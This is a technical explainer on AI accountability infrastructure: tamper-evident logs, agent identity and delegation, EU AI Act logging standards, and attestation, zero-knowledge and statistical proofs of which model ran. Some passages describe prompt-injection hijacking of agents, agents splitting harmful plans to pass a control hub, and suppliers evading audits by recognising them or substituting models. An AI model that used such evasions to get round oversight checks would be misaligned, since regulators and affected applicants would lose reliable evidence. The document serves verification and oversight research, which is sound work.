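An inclusion proof is only as trustworthy as the root it leads to. The operator therefore regularly signs a tree head, which contains the root, the number of entries and usually a timestamp. The signature stops the operator from later denying that it issued that root.

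A regulator who kept a tree head from March can ask in June for a consistency proof, which shows that the log still begins with the same entries in the same order. Suppose the log held entries A to D in March and A to H in June. The March root is the hash covering A to D, so the operator only has to supply the hash covering E to H. The regulator hashes the two together and compares the result with the June root. If someone had changed C after March, the values would not match. Logs of other sizes usually need more hashes, but the proof remains short.

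The operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one to the bank and the other to the regulator. Each version could pass every inclusion and consistency test, so the bank and the regulator would discover the deception only by comparing tree heads.

Outside witnesses can make this comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last tree head it saw and countersigns a new one only after checking that the two are consistent. Suppose the regulator and the bank accept only tree heads that two of three named witnesses have signed. Any two pairs of witnesses share at least one member, so the operator cannot get conflicting versions approved unless a witness cheats or loses control of its key. The witnesses handle only hashes, so they don't need to see any personal data. However, they protect an entry only once they have signed a tree head that covers it, so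 an operator that sends them a tree head once an hour has up to an hour to alter a new entry.

### Supply-chain transparency

Certificate Transparency already uses tree heads and consistency proofs to monitor the digital certificates that identify websites. The IETF has generalised the idea in its Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) architecture. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) compares it to notarisation.

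An issuer signs a statement, such as a software test report, and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, then adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. The receipt contains an inclusion proof, so anyone with the service's public key can check it offline. The service must also register its policy in the log so that auditors can repeat its checks. Issuers can register the same statement with several services to avoid depending on one.

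In June 2026, the RFC Editor published the architecture as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, which is the entry level of the IETF's standards track. The web interface for using a transparency service, IETF's *SCRAPI* (2026), was still a draft in May. SCITT was designed around software supply chains, but a service can register any kind of statement. The supplier of the loan model could therefore use it for scoring records, but would need another source for the fields those records should contain.

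Several individuals have proposed record formats for AI agents. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the agent's operator signs each record and an independent custodian runs the log. Another draft submitted to the IETF defines a common format for signed records of agents' conversations, so that auditors can read logs from different vendors. Anyone can submit an individual draft like these, and it expires after six months unless renewed. Participants have also discussed a charter for a new IETF group in the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*. A bank could build on the general SCITT standard now, but writing one of the agent formats into a long contract would be premature.

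### Tying an agent's action to a person or firm

An AI agent carries out tasks by calling other software, often without a person approving each step. A perfect record that "agent 4172 changed the credit limit" is of little use if nobody can establish who deployed agent 4172. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that agents have no legal personhood, so their authority has to come from a person or organisation.

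The most mature way to identify an agent is to have infrastructure software check properties of the running program, such as the account it runs under and the fingerprint of its software package, and then issue it a short-lived certificate. The agent can also sign each request with a private key, so that someone who copies its access token cannot use it elsewhere.

When someone delegates a task to an agent, a separate signed token is needed to record it. The token should name the agent and the person or firm it represents in different fields, and list what the agent may do. If agents share an access key instead, the log cannot show which of them acted. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which 45.6% of organisations relied on shared keys and only 21.9% treated agents as independent identities.

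Authority should also shrink each time one agent passes work to another. Suppose a loan officer who may approve loans of up to €50,000 authorises an agent, for one day, to prepare one application for up to €20,000. If that agent asks a second agent to fetch the credit report, the second agent should receive permission to read only that report. A service at the end of the chain would check every signature and confirm that each grant of authority falls within the one before it.

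Current systems handle a single step of delegation well, but according to Otsuka and colleagues, no production-ready standard lets every service verify a longer chain back to the original person. Services also lack a shared vocabulary for permissions, so software may be unable to determine whether "edit credit file" is broader than "update application".

An agent with valid credentials can still misbehave. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that the agent reads, and the hijacked agent will keep its valid certificate and token. Someone can also copy an agent and run hundreds of instances under one identity. These are serious security problems, but they do less damage to accountability, because a signed delegation still identifies the firm that gave the agent its powers. A court or regulator can ask that firm why its controls failed.

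### Matching records between organisations

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Each company's log may be accurate but not enough to show where the request went wrong.

In this architecture, each participant records its own part of the task. The user's system records the request, the agents record their actions and delegations, and the airline's service records the booking. Every message carries a shared audit context, which includes an identifier for the whole task, references to earlier events, and the identities of the acting party and the party it represents. An auditor collects the records with the same task identifier and follows the references from one to the next.

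Suppose the user's agent recorded that it sent a price limit of €200, while the agency recorded a request without one. The auditor then knows which message to examine. If the agency had signed an acknowledgement of the original message, it could not easily deny receiving the limit. Comparing the two logs also makes tampering harder, because a company that rewrites its own log will create a mismatch with the other company's. This offers less protection when the two companies collude.

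The Kühlewind and Birkholz proposal is an individual IETF draft from September 2026 and is incomplete. The web's existing format for tracing requests would need extensions for identity, delegation and changes in authority. Otsuka and colleagues consider matching logs across organisations an unsolved problem, because no standard ensures that the logs are consistent or even have compatible formats. Until one exists, firms that regularly deal with each other could agree on identifiers and retention periods by contract. This would be harder for agents that interact for the first time.

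### Requiring evidence before an action

Logs help people investigate after an agent has acted. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that an agent should also have to collect independent evidence before it takes a consequential action. The model for this is the way institutions already control powerful professionals. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug, for example, needs a valid licence and a verified patient record, whatever the doctor's reasoning. The proposed procedure has four steps:

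1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. A control system called the hub issues a random identifier for this request and lists the evidence it requires.
2. The agent asks independent sources to confirm the facts. Each source signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, confirms that nothing is missing, and applies a fixed rule. It refuses the request by default.
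4. If the rule allows the action, the hub performs it or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission. It adds the decision to a tamper-evident log.

In one example, an agent wants to release new software. The testing system must confirm that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code. The review system must confirm at least two approvals and no unresolved comments, and a security scanner must find no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities. The agent carries these attestations to the hub but cannot forge them, because it doesn't have the sources' signing keys. It cannot reuse last week's test result either, because that result carries a different identifier.

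A bank could apply the same procedure to lending by requiring signed confirmation from a credit bureau, an employer and a loan officer. An outsider could later check the signatures and reapply the rule to the same facts. This would be stronger evidence than the bank's statement that it checked everything.

The scheme still depends on honest sources and sensible rules. A source could sign a false answer, and a fact could change between the check and the action, though short expiry times make this less likely. An agent could also split a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the rules. The hub also does not help if the agent has another way to perform the action, such as a forgotten password that grants full access. Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof-of-concept implementation with worked examples but no measurements of delay, cost or resistance to attack. Contacting several outside services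 for every routine step would be slow, so the proposal seems best suited to rare, high-stakes actions, as Salfeld-Nebgen also concludes.

### Article 12 and the logging standards

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation. For remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition at a distance, the logs must record at least the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

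These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Article 12 does not require hash chains, outside witnesses or any other means of detecting edits.

Two draft standards fill in some of the detail: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard written to support Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the law. The European draft lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so firms that follow the European standard will also have to follow parts of the international one.

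National standards bodies voted on a draft of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026. That draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes typical components of a log entry, including a source identifier, an event code, the recorded data and a timestamp, which is recommended but not required. Software errors, suspected attacks, user requests and human interventions can all trigger an entry. An organisation chooses which events to log according to risk, and must explain and justify its criteria. It must also identify what it needs to protect the integrity and confidentiality of its logs, but the general requirements do not prescribe a method.

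ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, and its catalogue entry still gave that status in September. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards institute, already uses the designation ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but labels the European version a final draft. The ISO/IEC standard's European counterpart, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for public comment in May 2026 and is planned for publication in May 2027. That would leave firms about six months before the first high-risk duties apply.

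CEN defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's operation for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This would help the regulator in the loan case, but the definition does not require an account sufficient for the applicant.

If a potential harm is irreversible, the draft also requires firms to keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. The Act's general minimum retention period for deployers is six months, according to the compliance notes in BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, and an applicant could easily discover a mistake after that.

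### False and missing entries

A tamper-evident log shows that an entry has not changed since the operator committed to it. If the model received an outdated credit file, the log will preserve the outdated file. Solozobov describes a transaction that escapes review because stale data gives it a risk score of 0.62, when correct data would have given 0.85. Its record looks just like that of a low-risk transaction, so nobody opens a case that might reveal the error. RFC 9943 warns more generally that registration proves only that an issuer made a statement, and that the statement may be false.

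Permanent signatures still discourage lying, because an issuer can register a correction but cannot remove the original statement, which remains as evidence against whoever signed it. Independent records are a better defence against honest mistakes. If the credit bureau signs the file it sends, an investigator can compare it with the input in the bank's log. For the model version, hardware attestation can provide a statement signed by a chip, so the investigator doesn't have to rely on the supplier's claim.

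Missing entries are harder to detect. An operator can refuse to register a record, or register only the favorable ones. Sequence numbers can reveal that someone removed an entry after numbering it, because the numbers jump from, say, 4,817 to 4,819. Emirdag would make such completeness checks a condition of registration. Another draft submitted to the IETF requires a record of refused actions as well as permitted ones, which gives auditors evidence that a control worked. Neither method detects an action that bypassed the logging software.

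The most effective way to deter missing records is to penalize the party that leaves them out. Under SCITT, recipients should reject signed statements that lack a receipt from a service they trust. The bank could write this into its contract and refuse to use or pay for any score that arrives without a receipt. It could also compare the number of scores on its monthly bill with the number of log entries. A supplier would then lose money by leaving scores out of the log, although this check does not help if the bank and supplier both want to hide something.

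### Privacy and storage

Detailed logs collect the same personal information that privacy law tries to limit. They are most useful when investigators can connect events across systems and over time, which is also what makes them intrusive. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no current framework is useful for forensics while also providing meaningful privacy.

The conflict affects the log's integrity less than its content. A transparency service can store only hashes while the bank keeps the records under restricted access. If an entry is short, such as "refused", someone could guess it, hash it and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the entry before hashing prevents this. The bank can later delete the record and the random value without breaking the Merkle tree. In a dispute, it can show the regulator one applicant's entry and 640 bytes of hashes without disclosing anyone else's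 data.

Metadata can still reveal information. According to the RFC Editor text, observers can use it to learn the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its software. The timing of a bank's entries could also reveal how many decisions it makes. After a record is deleted, the remaining hash proves that the record existed but cannot be used to reconstruct the decision. The bank therefore has to keep records long enough for applicants to complain, and restrict who can read them during that period.

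Text records need relatively little storage, and making them tamper-evident adds little more. A complete Merkle tree for 1,048,576 entries contains 2,097,151 hashes, or about 67 megabytes. If each loan record takes up 10 kilobytes, the records themselves need about 10.5 gigabytes, so the tree adds less than 1%. Most of the storage is for the content, especially for systems that process video or agents that work for hours. ISO/IEC also cautions that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down.

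Solozobov suggests three levels of detail to control these costs: a light record with only the required fields, a sampled record with some context, and a full record. Sampling is reasonable for measuring a system's average performance, but it could leave a refused applicant with too little evidence to challenge the decision. At 10 kilobytes per application, a bank has little reason not to keep a full record of every refusal.

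## How can someone prove which model ran without revealing it?

The supplier's log may record which model version produced the loan refusal, but the supplier wrote the log and could have recorded the wrong version. Examining the model would be the obvious check, but the supplier has commercial reasons to keep it secret. A cryptographic commitment lets the supplier fix its choice of model without revealing it. Trusted hardware or a zero-knowledge proof can then link a particular result to that commitment. Statistical tests don't need the supplier's help, but they give weaker evidence.

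### Committing to the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they largely determine how it responds. The simplest commitment is a hash of the file that contains them. If a model has 32 billion two-byte weights, the file is 64 gigabytes and its SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash, and the supplier cannot later produce a different file that has the same hash.

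A plain hash leaks a little information, because anyone who already has a copy of the model file can hash it and look for a match. This might reveal that an expensive model sold as proprietary is a free download. Adding a random value before hashing prevents this, as it does for short log entries. A supplier that uses a Merkle tree can also prove facts about parts of the model without revealing the rest.

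*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, relies on a public registry for commitments, because a server that supplied its own could commit to whatever model it was running. Anyone can recompute the commitment for an openly released model. For a secret model, the commitment is useful only if another record, such as a test report or a regulator's approval, contains the same hash.

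The weights also don't determine the output by themselves. A supplier could run the committed weights with different hidden instructions. It could also save money by quantising the weights (storing them with fewer digits), which would change the hash and some of the answers. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) therefore proposes a commitment that also covers the number formats, the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing each word.

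### Attestation by trusted hardware

Chip makers design trusted execution environments (TEEs) to keep out even the machine's operator. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is running inside one. For a hosted model, it works roughly like this:

1. The machine starts the protected environment, and the chip hashes the firmware and software it loads. These hashes are the measurements.
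2. The software generates a fresh encryption key. The chip signs a report containing the measurements and the public half of the key.
3. The supplier checks the report and sends its weights in encrypted form, so that only this environment can read them.
4. The software decrypts the weights, hashes them and runs the model on the input.
5. The chip signs a second report, which adds the hashes of the weights, input and output to the measurements.
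6. The verifier checks the signature with the chip vendor's public key. It compares the measurements with those of software it trusts, and the hash of the weights with the published commitment.

The chip measures the software, which in turn measures the weights, so a verifier has to know that the software hashes the model it actually runs. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how auditors can check this when the source code is public. They compare the attested measurements with published fingerprints of the compiled code. Public logs preserve both, so an auditor can later find out what ran on a given day.

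Companies mostly sell this technology as a way to protect customers' data. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to release its full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that it does not log or leak prompts. Anthropic also wants to use confidential inference to protect its model weights from theft. The same technology could identify the model if the signed report includes a hash of the weights.

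Adoption is still low. Miller estimates that providers using TEEs handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) that pass through the AI marketplace OpenRouter each day. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference.

Attestation moves trust from the supplier to the chip vendor. A verifier depends on the vendor's signing keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to physical tampering and to leaks through side effects such as timing. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in commercial TEEs. Because the measurements cover the firmware, verifiers can reject machines with known flaws, but not those with flaws nobody has reported. Song adds that attestation tied to particular chips does not extend to other AI processors, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

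### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used a TEE to resolve a common standoff. A developer does not want to show an auditor its weights, and the auditor does not want to show the developer its test questions, because the developer could train the model to answer them. Their design has three stages:

- **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the TEE, software inside a TEE quantises it and signs a statement linking the hashes of the original and the smaller version.
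- **Audit.** The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads encrypted test code and data. The TEE runs the test and publishes the overall result in a transparency log, with a signed report that ties it to the hashes of the model, code and data.
- **Use.** A TEE loads the model, confirms that its hash matches the audited one, and answers a user's prompt. It signs a statement linking the model, the audit result, the prompt and the response.

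The third stage would help the loan applicant most, because it connects a test of the model to one decision. The researchers suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could similarly prove in court, after an accident, that the audited model was driving.

They built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves using Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, quantised to four bits each. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge (MMLU), summarisation and toxic language. For comparison, they ran the same quantised model on an ordinary processor and a 16-bit version on a graphics processor (GPU).

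| | TEE | Same number of processor cores, no TEE | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By Schnabl and colleagues' own prices, inference in the TEE cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. They give the overhead as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor. A run of 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the TEE and about eight minutes on the GPU.

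Most of the delay came from using an ordinary processor, since the TEE reduced speed by only about 10%. The TEE also roughly doubled the price because it required a larger machine. GPUs with built-in TEEs already exist, and the researchers expect them to cut the overhead to as little as five times. The prototype is too slow for a busy lending service, but running a few thousand test questions on it would be affordable.

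### A valid proof of a poor test

The signed report proves that specific code ran on specific data and a specific model and produced a specific result. It does not show that the test was adequate, and a report on a test with one easy question would be just as valid. For example, a credit model could pass an attested fairness test whose data included no self-employed applicants, and a self-employed applicant could not tell this from the cryptography.

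A model's score can depend on the test's design. On MMLU, the model scored 51.4% when the answers that the scoring program could not read were included, and 57.4% when they were left out. An auditor could choose either rule and obtain a valid attestation.

Preparation raises a similar problem, because the signed statement proves that the small model came from the large one but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the quantised model was 7.5 percentage points less accurate than the 16-bit version, partly because the two setups allowed different lengths of text. A regulator should hesitate before accepting an audit of one model as evidence about the other.

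*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to treaties. Even if inspectors confirmed that a model scored below some limit on a risk test, someone would still have to show that staying below the limit makes the world safer.

### The IETF's attestation architecture

Attestation already has a common framework, the IETF's Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) architecture, published as RFC 9334 in January 2023. It was written for computing devices in general and separates jobs that people often run together:

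| RATS role | What it does | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about its own state | The supplier's server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence | The chip vendor |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the measurements to expect | The software's publisher or an auditor |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with those values under a stated policy | An attestation service |
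| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's conclusion | The bank or the regulator |

If the supplier also runs the attestation service and publishes the expected measurements, the bank gets little more than the supplier's word. A regulator could therefore insist on choosing the verifier, and it could use the result without understanding chip signatures.

RATS describes two ways to deliver that result. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to the verifier. The passport model suits a bank that checks the same server thousands of times a day, while the background-check model suits a regulator that wants to apply its own policy.

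Genuine evidence can still be misleading if it is old, because the supplier may have changed the software since. RATS therefore covers ways to check that evidence is fresh, such as requiring the server to include a random number in its signed reply.

RFC 9334 is an informational document, so it provides a vocabulary and a structure but no requirements that a laboratory could certify a product against. A companion standard from 2025, RFC 9711, defines a format for attestation messages called the Entity Attestation Token. The token has general fields for software measurements but none specifically for model weights, hidden prompts or number formats, so a supplier could follow both documents and still leave out the facts that identify the model.

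Standards writers could fill this gap by writing an AI profile of the existing format, which would be much easier than inventing a new protocol. Companies have begun to propose their own specifications. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on one from OPAQUE, although its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips.

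### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets the supplier show that it computed an output correctly without relying on a chip vendor. Solberg writes the statement as

y = F(W, x, r)

where W is the committed weights, x the prompt, r a random seed that the server did not choose, and y the output. F is the exact procedure for running the model. The verifier sees the commitment, x, r and y, while W stays with the supplier.

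Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum of products. Many proof systems check such sums with a method called sumcheck. Suppose a prover claims that g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy adds up to 11 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The verifier can check the claim without adding up the cases itself:

1. The prover adds up the cases for y and leaves x open, which gives 5x + 3. The verifier checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11.
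2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 4. The expression 5x + 3 then gives 23.
3. The prover sends g(4, y), which is 7y + 8. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 8 and 15, add up to 23.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 5, and gets 43. It then checks that g(4, 5) really is 43.

A prover who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false expression in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random x the false expression will almost certainly give a wrong value, which a later check will detect. With n variables of degree at most d, the chance that a false total goes undetected is at most nd divided by the number of values the verifier can pick from. Sable picks from about 2¹²⁴ values, so the chance is negligible.

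The method saves little work on a sum with four terms, but a sum with a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds. In the last step, the verifier needs a value that depends on the secret weights, so the prover sends that value along with a proof that it matches the commitment. The prover can also generate the "random" choices by hashing its own earlier messages, which removes the need for back-and-forth with the verifier. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the prover masks the values it sends.

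This kind of proof requires exact arithmetic. Commercial models use floating-point numbers, whose rounding can change with the software, the hardware and the other requests the server is processing. Sable therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, which the supplier has to use to serve customers.

The replacement loses some accuracy. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, the replacements' scores on knowledge and mathematics tests were within 1.7 percentage points of the originals'. A lender would need to repeat its accuracy and fairness tests on the whole-number version, because its customers would get that version.

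### Proving times

Zero-knowledge proofs of inference have become much faster. In September 2026, Ansari rated them as needing further research, but two systems published that November suggest the rating is already too cautious for some uses.

| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | 388.3 seconds for one inference | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on an ordinary processor | Yes |
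| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | About 111 tokens per second, for batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, 398 seconds for 16,384 | No |

The zkLLM measurement comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and Solberg reports the other figures. zkLLM took 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per weight and token. Both 2026 systems ran on a single GPU.

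Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents its FlashProve system as a defence against routing services that secretly substitute a cheaper model and against attackers who tamper with responses. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable.

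These multiples compare proving with different baselines. Song notes that FlashProve's baseline is the time an optimised commercial-style setup takes to read a prompt, which is faster per token than writing a reply. Sable's baseline is its own serving software. The price is a better guide for a buyer, and Solberg estimates it at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

The two systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely continuation of a text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser criterion. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. Otherwise, a server could cut an answer short. For example, if a model wrote "refuse unless the applicant has a guarantor", the server could give a valid but badly misleading proof of the first word alone.

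Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so someone who collected about 19,000 of them could reconstruct the model's weights. Solberg recommends Sable for auditors of open models. A supplier with a secret loan model would need a system that hides the weights, as FlashProve does. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is also large, at 134.8 mebibytes, and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. FlashProve's proofs are about 18.8 megabytes per request.

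Errors in the proving software are another risk. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check the security of their protocol, but they have only tested the code that implements the protocol.

### Checking a sample of the computation

A supplier can avoid much of this work by proving only part of the computation. In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the server commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals those along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.44 milliseconds. But the proof includes the weights along the path, and it does not cover calculations elsewhere in the network.

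Song's FlashProve-Next selects random blocks of the computation and proves in zero knowledge that each is correct within a rounding tolerance. The supplier can therefore keep its normal floating-point model. If a fraction σ of the work is bad, the chance that k random checks find at least one bad block is

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

If half the work were bad, ten checks would catch the supplier 99.9% of the time. Song uses 105 checks for each of three kinds of work because a dishonest supplier could keep generating proofs until one passed. The calculation allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts.

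The method can miss small-scale cheating. At Song's default setting, a supplier could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Song chose this setting to catch common forms of cost-cutting, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model. Lowering the limit to 10% requires 691 checks of each kind and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof. Even 10% could be too loose for a loan decision, where changing one word can reverse the result.

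The prototype is also at an early stage. Proving a response from a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450.2 seconds of GPU time, and Song had not yet finished the argument that this version keeps secret information hidden.

Suppliers that already encrypt customers' data in other ways may also be able to use that protection to check the computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes protocols that do this. One was about 15 times faster than the leading zero-knowledge method on Llama-2-7B, but it gives weaker guarantees.

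### Statistical tests of model identity

If a supplier offers no evidence, an auditor can send it questions and examine the replies. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a supplier can make this difficult by substituting a slightly quantised model, switching models for only some requests, or recognising an audit and serving the promised model until it is over. To make audits harder to recognise, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends test prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

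Honest suppliers also differ in how random they make the replies, how they penalise repetition and what hidden instructions they add. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for this. Its test tries to reject the null hypothesis that the named model produced the replies under at least one legitimate configuration. It uses 16 to 19 configurations for each test setting to represent the legitimate ones.

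The auditor needs a copy of the named model and uses it to measure how surprising each reply is. A token that the model considered unlikely is more surprising. Each reply then gets a score:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Suppose the model's own replies to a prompt have an average total surprise of 24, with a standard deviation of 5. A reply with a total of 42 scores (42 − 24) / 5 = 3.6. API-TAIL adjusts for the supplier's randomness setting, which shifts all the scores together, then counts the replies that score above 3. It flags the supplier if this count exceeds a threshold set high enough that at most 5% of simulated honest audits would fail under any of the legitimate configurations.

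The researchers tested 26 honest services offering two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. With 200 requests per audit, no service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They also simulated suppliers that sent 10% of requests to another model. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test setting, the test caught the supplier at least 69% of the time, and the median was 99%. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes of GPU time.

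How likely the test is to detect a substitute depends on which model it is, how the provider serves it, and how the auditor makes the requests. In one setting, the auditor used the service like an ordinary customer, with its default settings and replies of up to 400 tokens. A 400-request audit then failed to detect an older Qwen release, served from the developer's own platform, at a 10% substitution rate. At 25%, a 200-request audit caught it 7% of the time, but caught the same release from another provider 98% of the time. When the auditor instead fixed the settings and limited replies to 30 tokens, a 400-request audit caught the release from the developer's platform 71% of the time at a 10% rate.

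False alarms also matter when cheating is rare. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 services, 100 of which cheat, and the test catches all 100. If the test had a 6.9% false-alarm rate for every honest service, it would also flag about 62 of the 900 honest services, so more than a third of those flagged would be innocent. Repeating the test might not clear them, because an unusual but legitimate configuration could trigger it every time. When a supplier fails the test, the regulator should therefore demand better evidence before considering a fine.

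Such a test would help the loan applicant little. It works on a batch of replies and cannot tell which model produced any single reply. It also requires a copy of the model, which outsiders won't have if the supplier keeps it secret.

### Claims about training

Some rules depend on how a developer made a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would reach that number in about 29 days. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have relied on developers' own figures, without an independent technical way to check them.

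Training records could support such a figure. During training, the developer would save the model at regular intervals, record the code, data and random seeds used in between, and commit to all of this as the run progressed. A verifier could later pick some intervals at random, repeat them on a computer it trusts, and check whether the results match the saved models.

If a run has 10,000 intervals and the records for 100 of them are false, repeating 300 intervals has about a 95% chance of exposing at least one false record. This takes 3% of the original computation. But if only one record is false, the chance falls to 3%. Rounding differences also force the verifier to accept near matches, which leaves room for small changes. Baker and colleagues list detecting records designed to fool this kind of check as an open problem.

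The same records could show that a particular dataset was used to train the model. It is harder to show that certain data, such as private medical records, was not used, because the verifier would have to search all the committed data and also rule out training that the developer never recorded.

Zero-knowledge proofs could allow some of these checks without giving the verifier the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Each proof covers a challenge of 512 tokens. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so these proofs are only spot checks.

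Records cannot reveal a second, secret training run. Hardware that measures the chips' total work could help a verifier check whether the declared runs account for all of it. Baker and colleagues consider security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. They expect that determined states could evade all of these until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are available sooner, although their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

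Current AI chips already have counters that track their operations. Ansari considers these the cheapest basis for metering but also the easiest to manipulate, because they were designed for finding faults. They could be good enough for regulating cooperative companies, but a treaty between rivals would need a separate, sealed processor to monitor the chip, and nobody has published a working prototype. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months, so these methods would not reach most credit-scoring models.

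### Choosing a method

| Method | Claim it supports | Who the verifier trusts | Cost | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Known software ran the committed model on this input | The chip vendor and whoever reviewed the software | About twice ordinary processor inference in Attestable Audits | Signed reports and expected measurements | Flaws in chips or firmware |
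| Full cryptographic proof | The output follows from the committed model | The proof method and its software | Roughly 40 to 95 times inference in the 2026 systems | Commitment, input and output | Cost, and the need for a whole-number model |
| Sampled proof | Most of the computation was correct | The proof method and its software | Rises with the number of samples | Commitment, input and output | Small-scale cheating |
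| Statistical test | A service mostly uses the named model | The auditor's copy of the model | Under $0.16 in fees for 200 requests | Ordinary customer access and a copy of the model | Cannot settle a single decision |
| Repeating parts of training | The sampled records are accurate | The computer that repeats the work | The share of training repeated | Code, data and saved models | Secret runs and forged records |
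| Hardware metering | Declared runs account for the chips' work | The makers and installers of the meters | New sensors or chips | Data centres | Immature technology and hidden data centres |

Attestation is most practical for routine decisions, since a bank probably worries more about a supplier cutting corners than about one that can defeat a chip's security. Full proofs make more sense for disputes. Sable's whole-number model always gives the same output for the same input and seed, so a supplier that kept the input and seed could produce a proof months later, when an applicant complains. At 6.4 cents per proof, proving a million decisions would cost $64,000, while proving only the 1% that people dispute would cost $640. The supplier would have to run the whole-number model from the start, because a proof made later with a different version might not reproduce the original refusal.

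## How can AI-generated content and model components be traced to their source?

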